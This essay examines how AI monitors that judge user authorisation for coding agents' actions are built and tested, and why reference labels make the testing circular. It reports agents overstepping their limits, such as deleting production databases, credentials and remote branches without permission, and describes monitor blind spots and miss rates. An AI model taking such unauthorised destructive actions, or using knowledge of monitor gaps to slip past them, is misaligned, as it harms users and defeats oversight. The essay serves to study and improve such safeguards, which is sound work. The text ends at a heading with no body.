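# Testing AI monitors that infer user intent: the circularity of the ground truth

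## What is a monitor that infers user intent, and how is it scored?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer, rather than only writing an answer as a chatbot does. The user of a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in a series of tool calls. With each call, it runs a command, edits a file or contacts a server, then reads the result and picks the next step. Coding agents often run on a developer's machine with the developer's access rights, so a wrong step can do serious damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites two cases. In 2025, an agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, together with a backup.

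The obvious safeguard is to ask the user before each risky step, but people tire of being asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. A high rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code put up for approval but only 3% of single permission prompts, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

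Both companies now offer to hand the approval to a second component, also a language model, which checks risky actions before they run. This component is a monitor, meaning that it watches another AI system and flags or blocks what that system does. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI keeps the monitor separate from the agent because the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, while the monitor's only task is to decide on the approval.

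### Checks that need intent, and checks that do not

Some checks don't depend on what the user wanted. A Claude Code user can write a rule that denies every command of a certain form, and the program applies it by comparing text. Anthropic recommends such rules for actions that must never run, whatever the user's intent. Text matching can miss commands. For example, a rule for commands that begin with `git push` misses the same push when the agent puts an option between the two words. A tester can find this error without knowing anything about the user.

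Most risky actions are harder to sort. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a user who asks an agent to remove build artefacts (files that the computer can regenerate) and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace this deletes a folder of regenerable files. In another, where the cleaning script is different, it deletes the source code and the whole version history. So the monitor has to work out what the command will do. It also has to compare that effect with what the user wanted or allowed because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a deletion that would be harmful in one task may be exactly what the user asks for in another. An intent monitor is a monitor whose verdict depends on that comparison, and intent inference is working out what a user wants from words, actions and context.

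Claude Code's monitor has `hard_deny` rules, which block an action even if the user asked for it, and `soft_deny` rules, which block an action unless the user has directly and specifically described it.

### Four things people call intent

"Intent" covers at least four different things, and a case from Anthropic's internal incident log helps to separate them. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a version-control program, a branch is a separate line of work. Copies of it can sit on the developer's own machine (local branches) and on a server that a team shares (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern it had built. Anthropic gives this as an example of what its monitor should block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

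The user's four-word request is on record. The user did not mention the server or specify how old a branch must be to count as old, and "clean up" need not mean "delete". Agents fill such gaps in different ways. Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Each agent kept a different selection of files, and three destroyed the only copy of a set of production credentials.

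What the user *meant* is the plan behind their words. They may have been thinking only of the clutter on their own laptop, or of the server too. They may also never have considered the difference, in which case there is no fact about whether they meant to include remote branches.

An action is *authorised* if the user permitted the agent to take it. What a user permits can be narrower than what they want to achieve. For example, a user may want old remote branches deleted but still expect to see a list before the agent deletes anything from a shared server. Anthropic explicitly requires its monitor to decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action relates to the user's goal. An overeager action is a step that an agent takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorised.

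Qu and colleagues treat overeager actions as failures of authorisation, not of skill, since an agent can complete the task and do damage along the way. They formally define an operation as overeager if it lies outside *A*, the set of actions that the prompt authorises "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive. A program can check for changes and sensitive reads, but deciding whether an action belongs to *A* still requires interpreting what the prompt implicitly authorises.

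What the user would *endorse* depends on their judgement after seeing the result, when they know more than they did when they typed the request. They may approve of the result or object to it. Three invented users show how much this judgement can differ from the rest. In each case, the agent deletes the same kind of remote branches.

| The user and the outcome | Meant it? | Authorised it? | Endorses it afterwards? |
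|---|---|---|---|
| Ana types "clean up old branches" and is thinking only of her laptop. The remote branches turn out to be dead, and she is glad to be rid of them. | No | No | Yes |
| Ben types the same words and wants the server tidied too, but expects to approve a list first. A colleague loses unfinished work. | Yes | No | No |
| Carla adds "on the server as well, no need to ask me". A colleague loses unfinished work. | Yes | Yes | No |

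### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code's auto mode includes an intent monitor whose design Anthropic has described in some detail. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plans in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Most actions never reach the monitor. Claude Code lets the agent use tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and take any action the user has approved in a standing rule. It suspends the broadest rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the edits through version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes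 to the monitor, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. The classifier is a language model with a long written prompt. Anthropic's original description named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, and Anthropic says the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to argue for an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool outputs because a file or web page may contain planted instructions (an attack called prompt injection) that could mislead the classifier. But without those outputs, if the agent tries to cancel a job using a number the user never gave, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

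Anthropic also tried putting the prose and the outputs back, which made the classifier worse on a test set of overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This last result is decent evidence that the user's words affect the verdict and that the classifier is not merely recognising dangerous commands.

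The check has two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers whether to block the action with a single token, yes or no. If it decides not to block, the action runs. Otherwise, the same input goes to the second stage, where the model reasons in writing before it decides. The model is prompted to compare the action with the block rules, then with the exceptions, then with the user's intent.

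The prompt is deliberately conservative about intent. Whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In the branch case, the user asked for a clean-up, and the agent chose the server, the pattern and the deletion, so the classifier should block the command even though it receives neither the list of branches nor the agent's explanation. Claude Code then gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent can look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

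Anthropic has since explained what counts as permission. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. "You can force-push" is also not enough, because it names no branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing one. After "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. It finds the ban by rereading the conversation at every check, so the ban can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long session and drops that message. The classifier now also receives `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions, and it gets a status report from Git before any command that would discard uncommitted work.

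In effect, these rules make authorisation depend closely on what the user said, and even a correct guess by the agent about what the user meant does not count. That seems a reasonable policy for destructive commands, but the classifier still has to infer whether a given sentence covers a given action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as consent to a force push.

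The policy also requires the classifier to identify which messages come from the user. An agent can hand part of its job to a subagent, a second agent that works under the first. In the subagent's transcript, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so everything in that instruction looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs a check when the first agent delegates, while the instruction is still recognisable as that agent's choice.

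### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026, does a similar job but only reviews actions that go beyond Codex's sandbox. The sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, that by default confine Codex's edits to the project folder and keep it off the network. When the agent needs to go beyond these limits, it files a request, and Codex sends the request to a reviewer, which is also a Codex agent, instead of stopping for the user. Deleting remote branches would reach the reviewer because it needs the network, and deleting local branches would too because the sandbox keeps Git's own folder read-only.

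OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer receives: user messages, the progress updates that the agent showed the user, tool calls, tool outputs, and the proposed action. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. OpenAI keeps the agent's progress updates and the tool outputs, both of which Anthropic strips. In the branch case, the reviewer could see which branches the agent had found, but the agent's framing and any text planted in a file could also sway it. Anthropic tested the fuller input with its own model, prompt and test set, so its experiment does not show that OpenAI chose badly.

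The reviewer weighs user authorisation against risk. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions may proceed where policy allows, high-risk actions need enough user authorisation and no deny rule against them, and critical-risk actions may not proceed. The reviewer's reading of the user therefore matters most for high-risk actions. If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the retry is also reviewed and can still be refused.

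### Error rates and the reference label

A monitor of this kind can go wrong in two ways, which a two-by-two table sets out.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is unauthorised** | correct block | false negative |
| **Action is authorised** | false positive | correct pass |

The false negative rate is the share of truly unauthorised actions that the monitor lets through, which is the number of false negatives divided by the top-row total. The false positive rate is the share of truly authorised actions that it flags or blocks, which is the number of false positives divided by the bottom-row total. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unauthorised, and the monitor blocks 15 of those 20 along with 49 of the other 980. Its false negative rate is 5/20, or 25%, and its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even with that low false positive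 rate, 49 of its 64 blocks are mistakes, because authorised actions are so much more common.

Lowering the false positive rate usually raises the false negative rate, and auto mode uses two stages to manage this tradeoff. Stage two re-examines only the actions that stage one flagged, so it can cancel blocks but not add them. This reduces false positives, but false negatives either stay the same or increase. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17% for the full pipeline. OpenAI publishes recall, the share of bad actions that the monitor catches, which is one minus the false negative rate.

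Companies do not always use the table's row names. Anthropic defines its rates over "dangerous" and "benign" actions. A force push that the user requested by name is authorised but also dangerous in the everyday sense, so its row depends on which word the scorer uses. Anthropic's description of overeager behaviour also changes in meaning, from what the user "would approve" to what the user "authorized or intended".

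To fill in the table, someone has to assign each action to a row. That assignment is the reference label, which a scorer compares with the monitor's verdict; many papers call it ground truth. The person, model or procedure that produces it is the labeller. Suppose the monitor blocks the deletion in Ana's case. A labeller who goes by authorisation puts the action in the top row and counts a correct block, while one who goes by what Ana would endorse puts it in the bottom row and counts a false positive. Agreeing to go by authorisation settles the case only if the labeller already knows what Ana permitted. A labeller can check for a banned force push by reading the command. For the branch deletion, the labeller has only the command and four words from the user, roughly the same evidence the monitor had.

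## Why does testing an intent monitor lead in a circle?

Whoever labels the branch deletion has to repeat the monitor's inference, so the monitor's score on that case depends on a judgement of the very kind that the score was supposed to assess. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. A monitor's false negative and false positive rates come from comparing its verdicts with reference labels.
2. For an intent monitor, a correct reference label states whether the user authorised the action.
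3. Where the user's words leave that open, a labeller who cannot consult the user has to infer it from words, actions and context.
4. Whether inference of that kind gives right answers is what the test was meant to find out.
5. So the test takes for granted, in its labels, some of the reliability that it was meant to measure.

The first premise holds for classifiers in general. For example, the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes how researchers measure a new medical test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of the best test already available.

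The circularity depends mostly on premise 3, which isn't true of every case. If a user typed "don't push", it's clear that they didn't permit pushes. When a test case has a planted intent, its designer knows the answer because they chose it before writing the case. Users may also remember what they permitted, although their memories can be wrong.

A good judge of what people want can grade a poor one, which is an objection to premise 4 because the test concerns one monitor's inference, not intent inference in general. But the scorer then needs a reason to think the labeller is the better judge on these particular cases. Testing the labeller would also take labels, which a third party would have to infer.

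A measured error rate is therefore, strictly, a rate of disagreement with the labeller. Turning it into a rate of error requires an assumption about the labeller's own mistakes. The number may still be right, and the monitor may still be good. *Circularity*, a chapter on inductive reasoning, argues that some circularities are benign, so finding one is only a starting point. We can partly calculate how much damage this one does.

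### What the labeller's mistakes do to the numbers

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unauthorised. The monitor blocks 80 of those and misses 20, so its actual false negative rate is 20%. It blocks no authorised actions. The labeller is equally accurate. It recognises 80 of the 100 and never labels an authorised action unauthorised. The scorer therefore always has 80 actions labelled unauthorised and 920 labelled authorised. Only the number of unauthorised actions that the monitor and the labeller both miss can vary.

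If the monitor and the labeller miss the same 20 actions, the monitor has blocked exactly the 80 on the labeller's list, so its measured false negative rate is 0%.

If the monitor and the labeller miss actions independently, the monitor misses 16 of the 80 actions the labeller caught, or 20%, which matches its true miss rate. But the monitor also correctly blocks 16 of the 20 actions the labeller missed, and the scorer counts these as false positives, giving a spurious false positive rate of 16 in 920, or 1.7%. Both miss the other four actions, and the scorer counts them as correct passes.

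If the monitor and the labeller have no misses in common, all 20 of the monitor's misses are among the 80 actions the labeller caught, and the measured false negative rate is 25%. In general, if both miss the same *k* actions, the measured false negative rate is (20 − *k*)/80 and the measured false positive rate is (20 − *k*)/920.

| How the misses fall | Missed by both | Measured false negative rate | Measured false positive rate |
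|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 actions | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly the same hard cases | 16 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Independently | 4 | 20% | 1.7% |
| On different actions | 0 | 25% | 2.2% |
| *True rates throughout* | | *20%* | *0%* |

Correlated errors distort the false negative rate. Errors are correlated here if the monitor and labeller get the same actions wrong more often than chance would produce. A shared capability is not enough to distort the rate, because the labeller has the same skill in every row and may be using the same capability as the monitor in every row.

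Medical researchers know this pattern well. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test misses half of the infected patients and raises no false alarms. If the new test's errors are independent of the reference's, its measured sensitivity (the share of infected patients it detects) matches the true value of 80%, but its measured specificity (the share of uninfected patients it clears) is too low. If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

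Independent errors leave the measured false negative rate accurate only because the labeller in the example raises no false alarms. Suppose it also mislabelled 9 of the 900 authorised actions as unauthorised. The monitor would rightly let those through, the scorer would count nine more misses, and the measured rate would be 25 in 89, or 28%. Labelling mistakes that are independent of the monitor's mistakes tend to make the monitor look worse than it is, while strongly correlated ones make it look better.

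Correlated errors can also rank monitors in the wrong order. A flawless monitor would block all 100 unauthorised actions, but the scorer would count 20 of those blocks as false positives. It would rank below the monitor that misses the same actions as the labeller and scores 0% on both measures. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* suggest that this kind of unequal correlation is the main concern. The measured difference in accuracy between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

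The row for hard cases is probably closest to what happens with intent. Suppose that 75 of the 100 unauthorised actions are plain and 25 are ambiguous. The monitor and the labeller each get all the plain ones right, and each misses 20 of the 25 ambiguous ones, at random. On average, both miss the same 16, so the monitor misses only 4 of the 80 actions the labeller marks as unauthorised. Its measured false negative rate is then 5%, when the real rate is 20%. The two sets of errors overlap only because the same requests are hard for both. Anthropic names ambiguous user intent as one of the conditions under which its classifier may let a risky action through, and a labeller is likely to misjudge ambiguous requests too. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes more generally that independence often cannot be assumed when a classifier and its reference rest on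 the same process.

### How much the labeller shares with the monitor

The circularity is greatest when the same model is both monitor and labeller. If it receives the same prompt and input in both roles, the measured error rate will be close to zero regardless of what users actually intended, apart from random variation between runs.

Changing the prompt changes some of a model's verdicts. The prompts for the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode differ only in the final instruction, yet by Anthropic's figures stage one alone misses 6.6% of real overeager actions, while the full pipeline misses 17%. Other mistakes are harder to fix this way. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to stop its classifier from reading too much into a user's consent, but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. If the same model supplied the labels, they would quite likely contain the same mistake.

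A looser arrangement uses a second reader with the same capability and the same evidence: a different model, a researcher, or a paid annotator who reads the transcript. Researchers can measure how much two models' errors overlap. But it is easy to treat agreement between two readers as stronger evidence than it is, even when one of them is human.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) contains a careful check of this kind. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and judges whether a nudge influenced the answer. A human annotator made the same judgment on 120 cases without knowing the monitor's verdicts, and the two agreed on 106. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73.

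The nudge had shifted the model's behaviour in all 120 cases, and the published counts imply that the human and the monitor both answered "no" in 76 of them. The researchers deliberately picked many cases that the monitor had missed, so this figure can't be read as a miss rate. The text may also have shown no trace of the nudge, so the human need not have been careless. Still, two readers can agree well and share many misses, and these misses are visible only because the researchers knew from outside the text that the behaviour had changed.

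Sometimes the annotators don't agree very well either. In *SERUM* (2026), five colleagues looked at video frames and judged whether the labels for the person's actions and intentions were correct. By majority vote, they rated 90% of the intent labels accurate. But Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was only 0.40 across both kinds of label. Alpha can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so this may exaggerate the disagreement. A more basic problem is that the colleagues were judging labels they had been shown, which is easier than working out for themselves what the person intended.

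Testing is least circular when the labeller knows something that the monitor did not. *OwlSight* (2026) gives its monitor the task, a model's written reasoning and a description of what to look for, and reserves final answers, tool outputs and outcomes for supervision. For auto mode, Anthropic collected its 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had denied the action or it was flagged afterwards. An employee who denies an action knows what they wanted, which the classifier can only infer.

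However, the extra information has to be relevant to permission. The invented users Ben and Carla each had a colleague who lost unfinished work, but only Carla had allowed the deletion. A labeller who learns only that work was lost knows more than the monitor did, but may still mark both deletions as unauthorised.

More time also helps. A labeller with an hour for a case can open the cleaning script and find out what `make clean` would delete. That removes mistakes about what a command does and mistakes from hasty reading, but it doesn't help when the request leaves out the point at issue.

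The remaining way to reduce the circularity is to find a labeller that makes *different* mistakes from the monitor. The labeller need not be better than the monitor, as the row for independent misses shows. Statistical corrections for imperfect labels cannot replace such a labeller. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations in which all the methods compared performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were dependent.

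### Thermometers

Other fields have faced versions of this circle, and some of their answers carry over. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists decided which thermometers to trust. NYU's lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain that nobody can observe temperature directly, so a thermometer maker infers it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that links height to temperature, but testing that law requires known temperatures, which would have to come from a thermometer. The choice of liquid mattered because mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agreed at 0°C and 100°C, but when mercury read 50°C, alcohol read 44°C and water 26°C.

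Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher from Geneva, tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water to produce temperatures he could calculate. Equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C, for example, should settle at 50°C. Of the thermometer liquids he compared, mercury came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton disputed that, and it's hard to see how anyone could have checked it without a thermometer they already trusted.

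In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with different glass, read 354°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct.

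Chang replies that measurement has never needed a perfect starting point. Scientists begin with a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. He calls this epistemic iteration. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, goes further and argues that when methods based on different theoretical assumptions produce the same number, the agreement is evidence of something in the world, not only of a consistent practice.

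Regnault's check works better for rejecting intent labellers than for certifying them. Annotators of the same type who keep contradicting each other produce poor labels, but those who agree may still share an error, as two mercury thermometers made of the same glass would. Agreement between a stranger's reading of the transcript and the user's own account is stronger evidence, because the two are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

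The comparison is limited because Regnault's check assumes that a real property has one definite value in a given situation. A user who never thought about the server may have no definite view about remote branches for the labellers to converge on. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, doubts for other reasons that gradual stabilisation will work for well-being questionnaires as it did for physical quantities. One reason is that ethical considerations affect what such a questionnaire should measure.

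### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins found a circle in physics while studying the search for gravitational waves. In the early 1970s, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. This could mean that the other detectors were bad or that there was nothing to detect. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) restates the difficulty. Running an experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has run it properly is that it gives the right result. But the dispute is about which result is right. Collins argued that scientists ended the dispute by agreeing on which experiments counted as competent.

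The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin answered that physicists had better grounds than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which takes Franklin's side, lists those grounds. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, while Weber's method of analysis failed to find such pulses. The critics exchanged data and programs, and they also ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data without finding his effect. Collins replied that a calibration pulse is a surrogate for a gravitational wave. It shows that a detector responds to the pulse, but physicists still have to assume that a gravitational wave would affect the detector in the same way.

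A planted intent works like a calibration pulse, because the tester put it there and so knows the right answer. Both sides of the dispute then have a point. If a monitor misses plainly worded planted cases, it has failed, and the tester can tell without interpreting a real user's intent. But catching them only shows that the monitor works on surrogates, and how far that result applies to real requests depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them.

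### Incorporation bias

Some medical studies are circular because the test under study helps to decide the diagnosis it is scored against, a problem called incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans for detecting faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study used the decision to operate on the shunt as its reference. Clinicians often rely on the test under study when they make such decisions, so the test is partly scored against itself. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of a blood test for infection in newborns, found the same problem in 10 of 18 studies, where the older test used for comparison was also part of the reference standard.

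The usual response is to hide the test result from whoever makes the diagnosis. According to the protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a comparison of two kinds of scan, showing an expert panel the scan under study may inflate the scan's measured accuracy, but withholding it may lead the panel to a wrong diagnosis. Panels can give an opinion first, then look at the scan and decide again, though the protocol rejects this as impractical on a large scale.

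The labels used to test an intent monitor can suffer from the same bias if the labeller sees the monitor's verdict or its written reasons. Hiding both is easy, and the labeller loses little because they can still read the transcript. But this removes only the monitor's direct influence. A labeller who hasn't seen the verdict can still misread "clean up the PR" in the same way the monitor did.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* distinguishes two claims about dental software that looks for disease at the root of a tooth. Researchers often score such software against experts who examined the same X-ray. That comparison can support the claim that the software finds what an expert would find in the image, but not the claim that it detects the disease. Similarly, labels from someone who read the same transcript as the monitor can support the claim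 that the monitor agrees with a careful reader. Showing that the monitor catches what users did not authorise requires evidence from outside the transcript.

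## Can another AI model supply the labels?

Reference labels are expensive when people write them, and the developer of a monitor may need thousands. A cheaper alternative is to have a language model write the labels, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. The tester gives the model a prompt containing the task, the standard and the material to grade, and the model returns a verdict or a score. Anthropic, for example, has had a model grade sessions.

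To label a case for an intent monitor, an AI judge would read the transcript and the proposed action and decide whether the user had authorised it. This is the same task the monitor performs, and the tester could use the same prompt for both. The judge was also trained on much the same text as the monitor, and it usually has no evidence beyond the transcript. No other labeller shares so much with the monitor, so the circularity is most severe here. A tester can try to reduce it by using a different model, a stronger one, or a panel of several. Most of the evidence on how much that helps comes from questions with known answers, where researchers can count the judge's mistakes.

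### Grading a question the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can grade answers to a question that it would get wrong itself. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 on maths and reasoning from the MT-Bench benchmark. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response against a human-written answer. Five of the six models then judged the same responses. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers knew which ones each judge had got right.

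In one version of the task, the judge sees a correct and an incorrect response and has to pick the correct one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the analysts and OpenAI's GPT-4o, grouped by the reference answer in GPT-4o's prompt.

| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.14 |
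| Written by a human | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When GPT-4o used an answer key it had written itself, its agreement with the analysts rose on the questions it could answer. On questions it could not answer, agreement appeared to fall, though the margins of error are wide. A human-written key raised agreement on those questions to 0.80. The other four judges showed the same pattern. The results were less clear when judges graded one response at a time. Four of the five agreed with the analysts somewhat more when they had their own keys, even on questions they had got wrong, but a human-written key increased agreement far more for all five.

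Pooling the questions hides most of this. With its own key, GPT-4o reached a respectable-looking kappa of 0.64 over all the pairs. A tester who saw only that figure would not know that the judge was close to guessing on the hard questions.

The human-written answers helped because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were right (agreement was 0.61 against 0.69, a difference that could be chance). Deliberately wrong answers lowered agreement to 0.21, well below the 0.46 that judges reached with no answer key. So a model can write the key, but somebody needs to check it. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

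The gain from human keys may be slightly overstated, because the analysts had the same keys as the judge when they marked the responses, so an error in a key would have misled both. The researchers had verified each finance answer at least twice, so I expect few such errors remained.

The judges also passed wrong responses more often when they had generated those responses. If a company builds its agent, monitor and judge on the same model, the monitor and judge may therefore both pass an overeager step by the agent as reasonable.

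### Mistakes that models share

A different model would make a good labeller if its mistakes were different from the monitor's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

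Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. All these models are old by now, but the trend suggests that better models may not solve the problem, because a tester who switches to a stronger judge gains accuracy but may lose independence. More recent evidence doesn't suggest that models have become less alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

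Shared mistakes distort grades in a predictable direction. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models and found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They didn't establish that similarity causes the preference, which would require making a model less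 similar to the judge without also making it worse.

Polling several judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. If *n* judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agree, and reports that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

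*SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for e-commerce data, is more encouraging because its panel of judges did better than any single judge in it. The 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, however, and by the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.8. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but nobody could have told from the votes which models were right.

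*SynthAVE* also gives separate correlations for judges from the same model family (0.53) and from different families (0.34), which allows a rough estimate of how much changing family helps. Suppose again that the monitor and the labeller each miss 20 of 100 unauthorised actions, so the monitor's true false negative rate is 20%, and that the labeller raises no false alarms. If their misses have a correlation of 0.53, both would miss about 12 of the same actions, and the measured false negative rate would be 9%. With a correlation of 0.34, both would miss about 9, and the measured rate would be 13%. A labeller from another family therefore helps, but on these figures it removes only about a third of the distortion. Correlations for judgements of intent could be higher or lower than these, which come from product data.

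### When one model ranks and grades

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, encountered the same circularity slightly earlier. Since 1991, the US standards institute NIST has sponsored an annual series of tests called TREC. Search systems return documents for a set of topics, and the person who invented each topic decides which documents are relevant to it. A team of about six contractors needs two to four weeks to produce these first-person labels for a typical task, so using a model instead is very tempting.

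Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues against using a model to supply the labels. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and a judge grading its results makes the same kind of prediction. If a model were the better predictor, developers would put it in the search system. Scoring treats the judge's predictions as the answer key, and no system can score higher than the key. A system that finds a relevant document missing from the key loses marks for it. If an older model produced the key, a newer and better model will therefore score below it. For the same reason, the flawless monitor in the earlier example ranked below one that repeated the labeller's misses.

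Soboroff accepts that a human-written answer key also sets a ceiling on the performance a test can measure. Choosing a labeller means choosing whose judgement to treat as ideal. For authorisation, the user's own verdict is a sensible ideal because the user, not a model, gives permission.

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when the same model both re-ranks search results and grades them. They first graded 60 search systems from a 2024 TREC task with Umbrela, a grading tool built on a language model. Umbrela and human assessors ranked the systems in nearly the same order, disagreeing on about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used Umbrela's grades to re-rank every system's results, and graded the new rankings with both Umbrela and humans. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's labels,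 but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human ones.

The re-ranking had also improved the results as measured by the human labels. Umbrela was useful as part of a search system, and for that reason it was an unreliable grader of systems that contained it. A monitor's developer can create the same circularity without running the judge inside the monitor, either by editing the monitor's prompt until its output matches the judge's labels or by training the monitor on those labels. Both methods bring the judge's mistakes into the monitor, and a test against the same judge will count those mistakes as successes.

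In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz recommends collecting fresh human labels on current systems in every round of testing, because checking an LLM judge against humans once covers only the systems that existed at the time. If the judge passes, developers start to build it into their systems, and the next generation then differs from the one on which the judge was tested. Varied prompts and panels of judges offer little protection, according to Dietz, because developers can build those in too.

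### What a reference answer does to a monitor

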